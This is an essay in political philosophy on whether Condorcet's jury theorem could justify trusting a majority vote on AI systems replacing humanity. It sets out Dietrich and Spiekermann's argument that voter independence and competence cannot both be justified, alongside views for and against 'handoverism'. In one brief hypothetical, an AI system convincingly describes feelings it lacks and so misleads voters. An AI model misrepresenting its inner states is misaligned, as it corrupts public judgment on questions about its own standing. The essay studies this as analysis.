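# Can voters be both independent and competent in a shared-evidence vote on AI succession?

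## What would a vote on AI succession decide, and what does the jury theorem say about it?

AI succession means AI systems taking humanity's place as the beings that hold and shape the future, whether people choose this or merely let it happen. Some researchers welcome the prospect and many people reject it. A vote is one natural way for a democracy to settle the dispute, and Condorcet's jury theorem seems to give strong reason to trust the result if the electorate is large. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the theorem in 1785. It was the first of the jury theorems, which describe how the chance of a correct majority depends on the number of voters and on assumptions about them. Condorcet assumed, roughly, that voters are independent of one another and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. If both assumptions hold, a large electorate choosing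 between two answers almost always picks the right one. But independence is doubtful in a vote on AI, because voters would have read much the same news, heard the same experts and put their questions to the same few AI systems.

No government has scheduled a vote on AI succession, so the case is a thought experiment. But some people expect the public to take up a similar question. The podcast London Futurists discussed a "political singularity", the moment when people realise that the most important political question is whether humanity should create an AI with godlike powers, and on what conditions.

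### Who welcomes AI succession and who rejects it

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected intelligent machines, the "children" of the title, to inherit the future. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, holds a similar view. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view on how the world should run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that succession, either to AI or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable.

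This is an argument that succession will happen, and someone could accept every step of it and still dread the outcome. Sutton gives separate reasons for welcoming the change. Sutton thinks that humanity's record so far is poor, and that the passage from replicating beings to designed ones is one of the great stages in the history of the universe. On this view, people are free to regard AI systems as their offspring and take pride in them. In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) recommended meeting the change with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Sutton also told Patel that any such change should be voluntary, which is at least a reason to ask people whether they want it.

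Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, puts more weight on the quality of the heir. His "worthy successor" is an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly let it determine the future of life instead of humanity. Sigal Samuel attended Faggella's New York symposium on the idea and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch now carrying it, and asked whether a better carrier might exist. One guest, a researcher at a large AI company, was content for humans not to survive, reasoning that the human spirit would live on in systems trained on human text.

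Opposition to AI succession became much louder in late 2026, and the view being opposed was often called "handoverism". *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) defines this as the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI, which would have the final say over the direction of the species. Such a handover is AI succession by choice, even if every human lives on in comfort. On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that a version of the view was common inside the AI company Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the description the same day. Amodei wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", in a post that *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026)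 quotes at length. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Altman and Greg Brockman set out the company's position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. Williams does not believe Amodei's denial and points to more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic.

Such denials do not rule out succession by default. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan, and that every alternative is at least as bad except not building superintelligent AI. Teslo (2026) recounts in *Handing over humanity* a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory who expected humanity's permanent disempowerment and did not prefer it, but saw no other option.

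Other opponents care less about who decides than about what would be lost. *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, attributes innate moral value to humanity as such. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) treats the matter as a decision that humanity now has to make and recommends the choice named in the title.

Voters also need to know that the vote considered here concerns only replacement by AI systems. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label obscures a second group, who reject replacement by AI but want transformed humans, merged with machines or uploaded to computers, to supplant the biological species. Torres opposes both proposals. They differ enough that a "yes" would be hard to interpret if the ballot combined them, as Sutton's phrase "digital intelligence or augmented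 humans" does.

### What would make an answer correct

A vote can authorise a decision, by giving the people who must live with it a say, or it can be a way to find something out. Amodei's appeal to legitimacy and self-determination concerns authorisation, which a vote can provide even if the majority is mistaken. Jury theorems concern only the second use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a procedure's merit in these theorems depends solely on whether it reaches the correct decision according to an external standard. If the question on the ballot has no correct answer, the theorems do not apply to it.

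Wording matters a good deal here. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, use the British referendum of 2016 as an illustration. Asking voters whether they *prefer* to remain in the European Union collects preferences. Asking whether membership is *better*, or *better for the UK*, raises two different questions of fact. The actual ballot paper used "should", and whether there is a fact about what a country should do depends on how one reads the word and on one's view of ethics. For AI succession the wording closest to a question of fact is this:

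> Would it be better for AI systems to replace humanity as the beings that hold and shape the future?

The AI systems meant here are those that would actually take over. "Better" means better all things considered, counting whatever beings turn out to matter, so a voter who marks "no" purely out of self-interest is answering a different question. If the two futures would be equally good, "no" is correct, so the question has exactly one correct answer, provided that the comparison makes sense.

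Both options are deliberately broad. The philosopher David Estlund points out that every option on a ballot combines many narrower ones, and Dietrich and Spiekermann show that this does harm when one option is far more specific than the other. Voters may then find the specific option so improbable in advance that they would usually reject it even if it were correct. A ballot that set one particular AI system, installed on a particular date, against every other possible future would have this problem. The drawback of the broad wording is that "yes" covers successions that nearly everyone would call disastrous as well as ones that Faggella would call worthy, and voters have to judge which kind they would get.

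The *state*, a term from probability theory, is the fact, unknown to the voters, that makes one of the two answers correct. In a criminal trial, the state is whether the defendant did it. Here it combines several facts, some of them empirical, including whether the successors would be conscious, whether their lives would go well, and what would become of the humans still alive. Faggella titled his podcast episode with the cosmologist Martin Rees *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. That recommendation depends on whether the successors are conscious, an empirical fact that nobody currently knows how to establish.

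The rest of the question is moral. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers what several accounts of why human lives matter imply about beings with more of the relevant quality. If richer pleasures and pains are what count, a machine capable of vastly more happiness might deserve much greater weight than a person. Beings with far superior rational capacities might have correspondingly higher moral standing if it rests on those capacities. Another view is that humanity has innate value as humanity. Two voters who hold different views on this could agree on every empirical detail of the successors' lives and still disagree about how to vote. A voter who is right about consciousness but wrong about the moral question may well vote wrongly.

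Finally, the standard of correctness has to be independent of the vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept many notions of correctness but exclude procedural ones, where an answer is right because the proper procedure produced it. Under a procedural notion, the majority could never be wrong, so we would learn nothing from its being right.

A fact of this kind may not exist. Dietrich and Spiekermann cite critics, including Duncan Black and David Miller, who suggest that there is often no truth for voters to track. A common version of this objection is that political choices concern values or preferences instead of facts. In Vox, Samuel raises a form of this doubt about AI succession, arguing that value is always value *to* someone and that there is no cosmic vantage point from which to assign it. Sutton, by contrast, invites people to set their humanity aside and take the point of view of the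 universe. If Samuel is right, a ballot question about what is "better" may have no correct answer if it doesn't specify for whom.

The encyclopedia entry has a reply that does not depend on winning this argument. Jury theorems need correctness facts of some kind, but these need not be facts about a moral order that exists apart from people. Constructivists hold that moral truths are made, for instance out of what the members of a society have come to share. A shared social fact would serve as the state as long as society has constructed it before the decision begins.

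For AI succession that condition is demanding. Societies agreed long ago that murder is wrong, but hardly any has had occasion to agree on what humanity owes to artificial minds. If a shared view first forms through the campaign before the vote, the standard changes along with the opinions it is supposed to measure. A constructivist can answer that older commitments, about suffering, consent or the duties of parents to children, already imply a verdict that nobody has worked out yet. That seems to me possible but far from obvious, and even then a standard constructed only by humans may favour humans. So we have to assume that a correct answer exists, though this is a weaker assumption than moral realism. Even if one exists, the available evidence may not reveal it.

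### Condorcet's theorem and why it holds

Suppose one of the two answers is correct. An odd number *n* of people vote, which rules out ties, and each votes for the answer they believe is correct. A voter's competence, *p*, is the probability that they vote for the correct answer.

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are independent and competent. Independence means that learning that some voters are right does not change the probability that another voter is right. Competence means that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and that *p* exceeds one half. Under these assumptions, the probability of a correct majority rises and approaches 1 as the number of voters *n* grows.

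The effect appears even with few voters. If *p* is 0.7, one voter alone is right with probability 0.7. With three voters, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. With five voters, that probability rises to about 0.837. The majority is right more often than a single voter because a mistake by one voter in three, or by two in five, is outvoted.

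For large electorates the reason lies in the law of large numbers, the principle by which the share of heads in a long run of coin tosses settles near the coin's true bias. Each vote is like a toss of a coin that lands on the correct answer with probability *p*. As the tosses accumulate, the share of correct votes closes in on *p*. Since *p* is above one half, a wrong majority would require the share to fall short of *p* by at least the fixed gap *p* − ½. The typical random deviation of the share, its standard deviation, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Sooner or later the gap is many times larger than any deviation one could reasonably expect. (That the probability of a correct majority also rises at every step, from three voters to five to seven, takes a separate and harder counting argument.)

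The gap between competence and one half can be tiny. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, 2012) gives the case of 100,000 voters with a competence of only 0.51, where the majority is right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. The expected number of correct votes is 51,000, with a standard deviation of about 158, so the majority is wrong only if the count drops by about a thousand, which is more than six standard deviations. With 1,001 voters of the same competence, the probability is only about 0.74, so almost all of the certainty comes from the size of the electorate.

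By the same arithmetic, if competence were 0.49, the majority of 100,000 voters would almost certainly be *wrong*. Whether the theorem favors the majority therefore depends on whether voters' competence is above or below one half, and nobody can look that up in a vote on AI succession.

The formula above for the standard deviation depends on voters being independent. When they are, one person's mistake is no more likely when others are mistaken, so mistakes largely cancel. If voters tend to make mistakes together, adding more voters does not make the mistakes cancel in this way.

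Dietrich and Spiekermann regard the theorem's near-certain probability of a correct majority as a warning. If the theorem applied directly to modern democracies, they would be essentially infallible whenever they chose between two options by simple majority, and they plainly are not. The mathematics is sound, so at least one premise must be false of real electorates. Dietrich and Spiekermann mainly suspect the independence premise.

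### Why a secret ballot does not make votes independent

A secret ballot makes votes *causally* independent, because nobody sees how anyone else votes and so no vote can affect another. But it does not guarantee the *probabilistic* independence that the theorem needs, which means that an observer could learn nothing about one vote from another.

Two people who live in the same town and have never met hear the same weather forecast each morning. It predicts rain on half of all days. Each person takes an umbrella with probability 0.8 when the forecast is for rain and 0.2 when it isn't, so each carries one half the time. If you see the first person with an umbrella, the forecast was probably for rain, so the probability that the second person has one rises from 0.5 to 0.68. This is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given that another is true. The two people's choices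 are also *correlated*, even though neither person influences the other. Their correlation is 0.36 on a scale from 0, where one choice gives no information about the other, to 1, where the choices always match.

Now suppose you heard the forecast yourself, and it was for rain. The second person has an umbrella with probability 0.8. Seeing the first person's umbrella doesn't change that probability, because the umbrella was only a clue to the forecast, which you now know.

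The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the general rule, known as the common cause principle, in 1956. If things are probabilistically dependent but do not affect one another, common causes produce the dependence, and it disappears once we hold those causes fixed. The forecast is a common cause of the two umbrellas. For voters, a common cause is anything that influences more than one vote.

Dietrich and Spiekermann apply this to a government that asks a group of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is imminent. The government prevents the economists from communicating, but they all read the same published figures. If these figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will make the same mistake. They may also share a false theoretical assumption. Even the weather could contribute to a shared error, if it gives all of them a headache. Consulting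 more economists of the same kind would not remove any of these errors.

Votes on AI succession would have common causes of each sort. A widely reported expert statement that AI systems are, or are not, conscious would reach millions of voters, and so would an AI system's standard reply to the same question. Shared concepts are less visible, as when people learn to think of AI systems as "offspring" or as "tools" before they consider any argument. There may also be shared pressures that have no bearing on the truth. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* proposes that ideas presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable will tend to spread because they relieve the pain of thinking about AI's risks. If so, some "yes" votes would have a common cause other than evidence, and fear of change could be such a cause for "no" votes.

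As the encyclopedia entry points out, public debate makes people causally dependent on one another, but their votes remain causally independent if they then vote in secret. Debate does give the votes more causes in common, because it spreads arguments and information.

These correlations are usually positive, so voters tend to be right together and wrong together. The following example shows why. Suppose all voters rely on the same body of evidence about AI succession, which points to the correct answer with probability 0.8, and each voter independently reads it correctly with probability 0.7. A voter can be right either by correctly reading evidence that points the right way (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56) or by misreading evidence that points the wrong way (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). Each voter's competence is therefore 0.62, which is above one half.

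Learning that one voter was right raises the probability that the evidence points the right way from 0.8 to about 0.90. That in turn raises the probability that a second voter is right from 0.62 to about 0.66. Condorcet's independence premise is therefore false for these voters, even though they have not spoken to each other and the ballot was secret.

Reichenbach's principle also indicates that the votes become independent again once the shared evidence is held fixed. Each voter is then right with probability 0.7 if the evidence points the right way and 0.3 if it points the wrong way, regardless of how the others vote. The votes are independent in both cases, but no voter is competent in the second.

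## Why can independence and competence not both be justified for the same vote?

Dietrich (2008) argues in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that the theorem's two premises, voter competence and independence, can each be justified but not both together, because the justifications rely on different notions of probability. Someone who wants to trust a large majority on AI succession could defend competence by arguing that people answer most yes-or-no questions better than a coin toss would. They could defend independence by arguing that, once we account for everything the voters have read and heard in common, one person's vote gives no further information about another's.

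### An argument that seems to justify both premises

Dietrich's example is a panel of judges who must convict or acquit a defendant. Convicting is correct if and only if the defendant committed the crime. In a particular case a judge may well be wrong, for instance because an innocent defendant confesses to protect the real murderer. But such cases are exceptions, so each judge is right more than half the time across the large class of criminal cases, which seems to establish competence.

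Independence seems harder to justify than competence, because judges who hear the same witnesses and deliberate together tend to be right or wrong together. The usual defence is to take probabilities *given* the case, with its exact evidence and deliberation. Nothing else could then connect the judges' votes, as long as they don't see each other's ballots. So the judges seem to be both competent and independent, and a large enough panel would almost never be wrong.

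Condorcet's theorem needs independence and competence to hold under the same probability, but the defences of the two premises use "probability" in different senses. Dietrich writes that "one cannot have it both ways". The defence of competence relies on a case drawn at random from a large class, whereas the defence of independence relies on one fixed case.

The same mistake is easy to make about the voters whose shared evidence on AI succession points the right way with probability 0.8. Their votes are independent only if we hold the evidence fixed, and then their competence is 0.7 if the evidence is good and 0.3 if it is misleading. Their competence of 0.62 is an average over both cases. In an electorate of 100,001, the majority would almost certainly be wrong whenever the evidence is misleading, which happens one time in five. Anyone who put 0.62 into Condorcet's formula would miss this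 and conclude that the majority is all but certain to be right.

### What belongs to a decision problem

To distinguish the two notions of probability, Dietrich defines a *decision problem* as the task of finding a particular correct answer (the state *x*) under particular circumstances (*c*). Two trials with the same true verdict but different witnesses are therefore different decision problems.

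Some circumstances are evidence, such as fingerprints, a witness report, the defendant's facial expression or the deliberation. Others have no bearing on the truth but still affect the voters. Dietrich mentions the temperature of the courtroom and birds singing outside, which might make the judges optimistic and incline them to believe the defendant is innocent. In a vote on AI succession, the evidence would include research on machine consciousness and the arguments of the campaign. A frightening film released the week before the vote could sway millions of voters without giving them any information.

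The circumstances do not include causes that affect only one voter, such as sleeping badly or skimming an article that everyone else read closely. These private causes have to stay random because they are the source of a vote's uncertainty once the problem is fixed. If the description of the problem included them, it would settle every vote in advance and leave no probabilities to discuss.

In the running example, the shared evidence is the only common cause, and voters misread it independently of one another. Assume that the evidence is equally reliable whichever answer is correct. Each voter's competence is 0.7 when the evidence points to the correct answer, which makes the problem easy, and 0.3 when it is misleading, which makes the problem hard. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, call this pattern the Easy/Hard Dichotomy, in which every voter has the same competence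 *p* above one half on all easy problems and 1 − *p* on all hard ones.

### The theorem for one fixed problem

Suppose that both the state and the circumstances are fixed, although nobody need know what they are. Probability here means objective chance, and the only remaining source of chance is the voters' private causes. Dietrich states the premises of this *fixed-problem* version as follows:

- **(Ind)** The votes are independent.
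- **(Com)** Each voter's competence on this problem, the probability *pᵢ* of voting for *x*, exceeds one half and is the same for everyone.

If independence and competence both hold, the probability of a correct majority tends to 1 as the electorate grows. Voters need not be equally competent as long as their average competence converges to a value above one half, so many of them may be right less than half the time.

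(Ind) can be defended with Reichenbach's common cause principle. The votes don't affect each other, and the circumstances include every cause the votes share, so holding the circumstances fixed removes the correlation. Leaving out even one common cause can leave the votes correlated. For example, if high temperatures impair judgement and the circumstances don't include the temperature, a correct vote by one judge is evidence that the room was cool, which makes a correct vote by the next judge more likely.

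(Com) holds for most problems, because most have no misleading circumstances. But nobody can tell whether it holds for this one, because circumstances are misleading only in relation to the truth, which is what the voters are trying to find. An observer may see that everything in the news suggests "yes" and conclude that almost everyone will vote "yes". It follows only that the voters' competence is close to 1 if "yes" is correct and close to 0 if "no" is correct, and the observer would have to know the answer already to tell which. Dietrich adds that establishing competence on a specific problem might be even harder than answering the question itself.

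The observer can't work out the voters' competence from the vote count either. Suppose 70 percent of a very large electorate in the running example vote "yes". The observer can infer that the shared evidence points to "yes", but the voters' competence was 0.7 if "yes" is correct and 0.3 if "no" is correct. Ten times as many voters would make the 70 percent figure more precise, but it would still be compatible with both.

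Dietrich acknowledges that holding so much fixed may also leave little chance in how people vote if all the evidence is public. Only private accidents such as a bad night's sleep still vary, and they may make little difference. They would not affect a perfectly rational voter, whose beliefs respond only to evidence, so that voter's competence on the problem would be exactly 1 or exactly 0. If everyone were like this and had started from the same beliefs, a million voters would do no better than one, even though (Ind) would be true of them.

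### The theorem for a problem drawn at random

Most writers on the jury theorem, Dietrich suspects, have something broader in mind, a random process that produces the decision problem as well as the votes. There are good reasons to think this way. Anyone who wants to justify majority rule as an institution has to consider all the questions that people will decide by it, including those with misleading evidence. In this *variable-problem* version the state *X* is itself random, and the premises become:

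- **(IND)** The votes are independent given that "yes" is correct, and also independent given that "no" is correct.
- **(COM)** Whichever answer is correct, each voter's probability of voting for it exceeds one half and is the same for everyone.

Both premises hold the correct answer fixed, but not the circumstances. The handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* explains that the correct answer must be held fixed because one answer is often easier to recognise than the other. If guilt is easier to detect than innocence, a juror's being right is a sign that the defendant is guilty, and therefore that the next juror is right too. A disastrous AI succession might likewise be easier to recognise than a good one. Votes would then be correlated through the correct answer alone, and (IND) removes this source of correlation by holding that answer fixed.

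(IND) and (COM) together imply that the probability of a correct majority tends to 1 as the number of voters grows, whichever answer is correct. They also imply that someone who learns that a huge majority voted "yes" should become practically certain that "yes" is right. A supporter of the vote would like to draw this inference.

In this version, (COM) is plausible because competence now means, roughly, the proportion of problems in a class that a voter gets right, and misleading circumstances are normally in the minority. However, it is hard to choose the class for a question that humanity may face only once. In the running example, (COM) is true by construction because each voter's competence is 0.62 whichever answer is correct.

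But (IND) is false. Suppose, Dietrich says, we learn that "1" is the correct answer and that 99 of the first 100 voters chose "0". Most likely something misled them, such as misleading evidence. If so, it probably misled the remaining voter too. Under (IND), however, once we know the correct answer, we could infer nothing about the remaining voter from the failures of the other 99.

Far less extreme cases have the same effect. In the running example, learning that one voter is right raises the probability that another is right to about 0.66. Learning that the first voter is wrong lowers the probability that the evidence points the right way from 0.8 to about 0.63, and the probability that the second voter is right falls to about 0.55. Now suppose we know the correct answer and learn that seven out of ten voters missed it. The probability that the evidence is misleading is then 0.88, and the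 probability that the eleventh voter is right is only about 0.35.

If circumstances ever make voters better or worse *together*, whether one is right is correlated with whether another is, even if each votes in isolation. Let *q* be a voter's competence on a particular problem, which varies with the circumstances. Given the problem, two equally competent voters are both right with probability *q*², so over all problems they are both right with a probability equal to the average of *q*². If they were independent over all problems, that probability would be the square of the average of *q*. The difference between the two is the variance of *q*, which is zero only if *q* never varies. In the example, the average of *q*² is 0.8 × 0.49 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.41 and the square of the average is 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.3844, so the variance is 0.0256.

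Dietrich considers the failure of the independence premise (IND) more severe, in one respect, than the trouble with the competence premise (Com). We know that independence is false for a variable problem, whereas we merely don't know whether competence is true for a fixed one.

### How much to hold fixed

In their 2021 encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann restate the argument in a way that covers both versions and everything between them. The first step is to choose which *facts* to hold fixed. These might be none at all, the correct answer, or the correct answer together with all common causes. Conditional independence requires the voters to be independent given those facts, and conditional competence requires every voter to be right with a probability above one half given those facts. Both conditions must hold whatever the facts turn out to be. Any choice of facts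 that satisfies both would yield a jury theorem with Condorcet's conclusion.

Independence is plausible only if we hold many facts fixed, ideally all the common causes of the votes. But each fact we hold fixed narrows the class of problems we are considering, and competence is plausible only if we hold few fixed, ideally none. For example, people are probably right more often than not when judging whether defendants are guilty, but probably wrong more often than not in cases where the witnesses seem honest and are lying.

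For the running example the choices look like this:

| What we hold fixed | Are the voters independent? | Are they competent? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No. One voter's being right raises another's probability from 0.62 to about 0.66 | Yes, with 0.62 |
| The correct answer | No, and the correlation is just as strong | Yes, with 0.62 whichever answer is correct |
| The correct answer and the shared evidence | Yes | With 0.7 if the evidence points the right way, but not if it is misleading, when the figure is 0.3 |

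Holding some common causes fixed and letting others vary does not justify both independence and competence if one of those causes can mislead most voters. If we let that cause vary, it will normally make the votes correlated, and if we hold it fixed, we have to allow for the case in which it has misled most voters. News coverage of AI or the standard answers of a widely used AI system could be such a cause.

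The plausible half of the first version is independence given the full problem, and that of the second is competence on average. These two assumptions are compatible, and both hold in the running example. But the handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* points out that together they don't even guarantee that larger groups do better. In a different electorate, competence might be 0.95 on the 40 percent of problems that are easy and 0.4 on the 60 percent that are hard, which again averages 0.62. If that electorate were very large, its majority would be right on the easy problems and wrong on the hard ones, so it would be right only 40 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for a single voter picked at random.

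Independence and competence are still logically compatible. Both hold in the running example whenever the evidence points the right way. Both would even be *justified* together if voters were competent in all possible circumstances. Suppose that bad evidence only confused people and lowered their competence from 0.7 to 0.55. Their votes would still be correlated if the evidence varied, because voters would be more competent with good evidence than with bad. But given either kind of evidence, they would be independent and competent, and a large enough majority would almost surely be right.

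So the conflict arises because, in real decisions, circumstances sometimes mislead most people. Denying this for AI succession would mean claiming that no realistic combination of news, expert opinion, campaign arguments and AI answers would lead the average voter to the wrong side. I see no reason to believe that about a question on which experts disagree and nobody has experience. Dietrich and Spiekermann allow one potential exception, in which each voter generates fresh evidence independently of the others. For ordinary cases, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) keep independence given the problem and replace the competence premise with a weaker one.

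### Does public discussion destroy independence?

Dietrich's distinction also settles an older dispute about whether discussion among voters undermines Condorcet's theorem. Estlund (1994) recounts in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that the philosopher John Rawls thought people's votes were clearly not independent, since discussion influences their views, and concluded that the simpler kinds of probabilistic reasoning do not apply. The political scientist Bernard Grofman and the sociologist Scott Feld similarly wrote in 1988 that the theorem concerns voters who make up their minds without group deliberation. If they were right, a long public debate about AI succession would count against the result, and the ideal electorate would never have discussed the subject.

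*Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989) presents both sides of the dispute, and its contributors include Grofman and Feld. In it, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that independence is a mathematical idea compatible with many kinds of interaction. It fails if one voter chooses an option just because another did, but not merely because one voter persuades another with an argument. People in the same society read the same newspapers and argue in the same coffee shops, so their competences depend on one another. But the theorem takes competence as given, however people acquired it. Waldron therefore recommends assessing competence just before the vote, when the discussion is over. Independence then depends on how people exercise their competence from that point on.

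In their reply, Grofman and Feld concede much of this. They mean independence only in the technical sense that Condorcet's theorem requires, which they say does not by itself rule out communication or shared knowledge and values.

According to Dietrich, Waldron and Rawls are both right, but about different probabilities. If we hold the discussion fixed as it went, it is part of the circumstances and creates no correlation between the votes, as Waldron says. If we leave open how the discussion might go, one voter's mistake is a sign that it went badly, so the votes are dependent, as Rawls says.

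The running example shows a drawback of Waldron's recommendation. Suppose the shared evidence is what voters take away from a national debate. Their competence just before the vote is then 0.7 if the debate went well and 0.3 if it went badly, and only someone who knew how it had gone could say which. The figure of 0.62 is an average over debates that might have taken place, so it is never the voters' competence at the moment Waldron has in mind. Discussion can confirm prejudices as well as correct them, and Waldron admits that it may not raise average competence to the level at which majority voting helps. Condorcet had already remarked that if voters do worse than chance there must be a reason, and he thought the reason was their prejudices.

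Estlund goes further than Waldron and argues that common influences do not determine whether voters are independent. Estlund imagines two voters and an opinion leader who does not vote. The leader is right with probability 0.8. Each voter has a 0.6 probability of agreeing with the leader and a 0.6 probability of being right. Estlund then assigns probabilities to the eight possible combinations so that the first voter's probability of being right is still 0.6 if the second voter is right. The two voters are independent in Condorcet's sense, although both defer to the same person more often than chance.

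Estlund's example is sound, but it depends on a coincidence. In his figures, the two voters always agree when the leader is wrong. When the leader is right, they agree only 40 percent of the time, whereas voters of the same competence who responded to the leader separately would agree about 53 percent of the time. The two effects cancel exactly. By Reichenbach's principle, something besides the leader must be connecting the voters. If the leader were the only connection, and both voters were right more often when the leader is right, their being right would be positively correlated. Estlund therefore shows that a common influence does not *logically* imply correlation. But this gives little reason to expect independence among millions of people who follow the same few sources about AI, because nothing would keep the effects so precisely balanced.

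### Whose probability matters

So far the probabilities have been objective chances, which people usually don't know. Someone deciding whether to trust the result also needs probabilities, but these describe that person's own uncertainty. Dietrich calls this person a social planner, who has to choose between two options or decide whether to write majority rule into a constitution. For AI succession, the planner might be a parliament that has called an advisory referendum, or a citizen on the losing side who wonders whether to reconsider.

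A planner is normally unsure about the voters and the circumstances that shaped their views, so the planner's beliefs resemble the variable-problem version. The probability that measured a voter's competence now measures how strongly the planner believes that the voter is right, and Dietrich suggests calling this trust. A planner who mistakes an incompetent voter for a brilliant one will give that voter a probability close to 1. Moderate trust in ordinary voters is usually reasonable. But independence fails within the planner's beliefs, because learning that many voters were wrong would reduce the planner's trust in the rest, so the planner need not be nearly certain that a large electorate is right.

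Someone who is confident, but not certain, that the circumstances are favourable still gives some probability to misleading circumstances, and under those probabilities the votes are correlated. A supporter of the vote can therefore fairly answer the complaint that competence on a fixed problem is unknowable by saying that we rarely *know* such things and that confidence is enough, but this confidence does not justify independence. Suppose the planner begins with no leaning towards "yes" or "no" and accepts the figures of the running example. A majority of 70 percent among a hundred million voters shows beyond reasonable doubt which way the shared evidence points. The planner's confidence that the majority is right is then 0.8, the same as the prior confidence that the evidence points the right way, and adding more voters cannot raise it.

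A planner at the other extreme is certain about the whole decision problem, including the state. Dietrich notes that this case is unusual and uninteresting, since such a planner already knows the correct answer and need not care what the majority thinks. A more realistic planner may have no information that distinguishes one voter from another. Dietrich describes a theorem by Krishna Ladha that fits this situation and does not assume independence. The theorem implies that, under some further technical conditions, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, but its reliability does not approach certainty except in extreme cases.

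Since the 1990s, economists have studied voting as a game in which each player reasons about what the others know, and in many of these models it is not rational for everyone to vote sincerely. In these models, a voter's probability of being right expresses what the *other* players believe about that voter. Dietrich welcomes the progress on sincerity, which the older literature took for granted. But the models commonly assume that the voters' private pieces of information are independent, and Dietrich advises caution about that assumption because the players, too, are uncertain about the problem.

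The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* notes that an approach based on subjective probabilities leaves open who should hold them. In a dispute over AI succession, whose probabilities are used could affect how people react to the result. Someone who thinks public information about AI is mostly sound might put the probability that it points to the correct answer at 0.8, and would take a huge "yes" majority as good evidence for "yes". Someone who thinks the companies building these systems have distorted the debate might put that probability at 0.4. If this second person also started with no leaning and agrees about how voters read the evidence, they should respond to the same majority by assigning a probability of 0.6 to "no" being correct.

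## Can anyone know that voters are competent on a question asked only once?

A supporter of the vote has to justify putting the probability that the shared evidence points the right way at 0.8 rather than 0.4. They could examine the evidence on AI succession directly, look at how people have done on similar questions, or try to infer the voters' competence from the result.

### Why examining the question itself does not help

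An observer who reads everything the voters read can work out which answer the evidence leads them toward. But as Dietrich points out, nobody can tell whether that answer is correct without answering the question on the ballot.

Assessing voters' competence may be harder than finding the correct answer, as Dietrich suspects. An observer who knows only that "no" is correct still has to find out which way the news, the campaign and all the other common causes push the voters.

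Testing voters' general abilities doesn't show that they are competent on a particular question. The handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* imagines an innocent defendant who happens to look exactly like the murderer in CCTV footage. Jurors will rarely get this case right, except perhaps by not paying attention to the footage, yet they would still pass tests of intelligence and diligence. A comparable case for AI succession would be an AI system that describes its feelings convincingly but has none. The voters who had listened to it most carefully might be the most likely to vote wrongly.

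### Which questions are similar enough?

An insurer cannot know whether a particular customer will die this year, so it uses the death rate among similar people. But a customer may both smoke and run marathons, and smokers and marathon runners have different death rates. This is the *reference class problem*, which, according to Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too*, arises when we can classify something in various ways and its probability changes with the classification.

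Philosophers usually regard the reference class problem as a difficulty for frequentists, who define a probability as a frequency within a class of cases. Hájek argues that the rival interpretations have their own versions of it, including subjectivism, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. For example, the philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors interpret a probability as a degree of belief about the individual patient. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that the doctor must still decide which objective considerations should constrain that belief, so the reference class problem returns. A parliament that described its figure of 0.8 as merely a degree of belief would face the same question.

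A voter's competence in a class of problems is an average over that class, so anyone could make a voter look incompetent by choosing a class that contains only questions the voter gets wrong. To rule this out, Dietrich requires a "natural" class, meaning that drawing a problem from it at random represents a realistic or interesting kind of chance. A criminal court's caseload is a natural class because the court faces one such case after another. A vote on AI succession has no caseload, and several different classes seem natural for it.

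The running example shows how much the choice can matter. If a share *m* of the questions in a class comes with misleading evidence, each voter's competence in that class is 0.7 × (1 − *m*) + 0.3 × *m*, which equals 0.7 − 0.4*m*. It exceeds one half only if fewer than half of the questions come with misleading evidence. The shares in this table are hypothetical:

| Class of questions | Share with misleading evidence | Competence |
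|---|---|---|
| All yes-or-no political questions | 10% | 0.66 |
| Judgments about new technology | 30% | 0.58 |
| Irreversible choices | 40% | 0.54 |
| Judgments about which beings matter morally | 60% | 0.46 |

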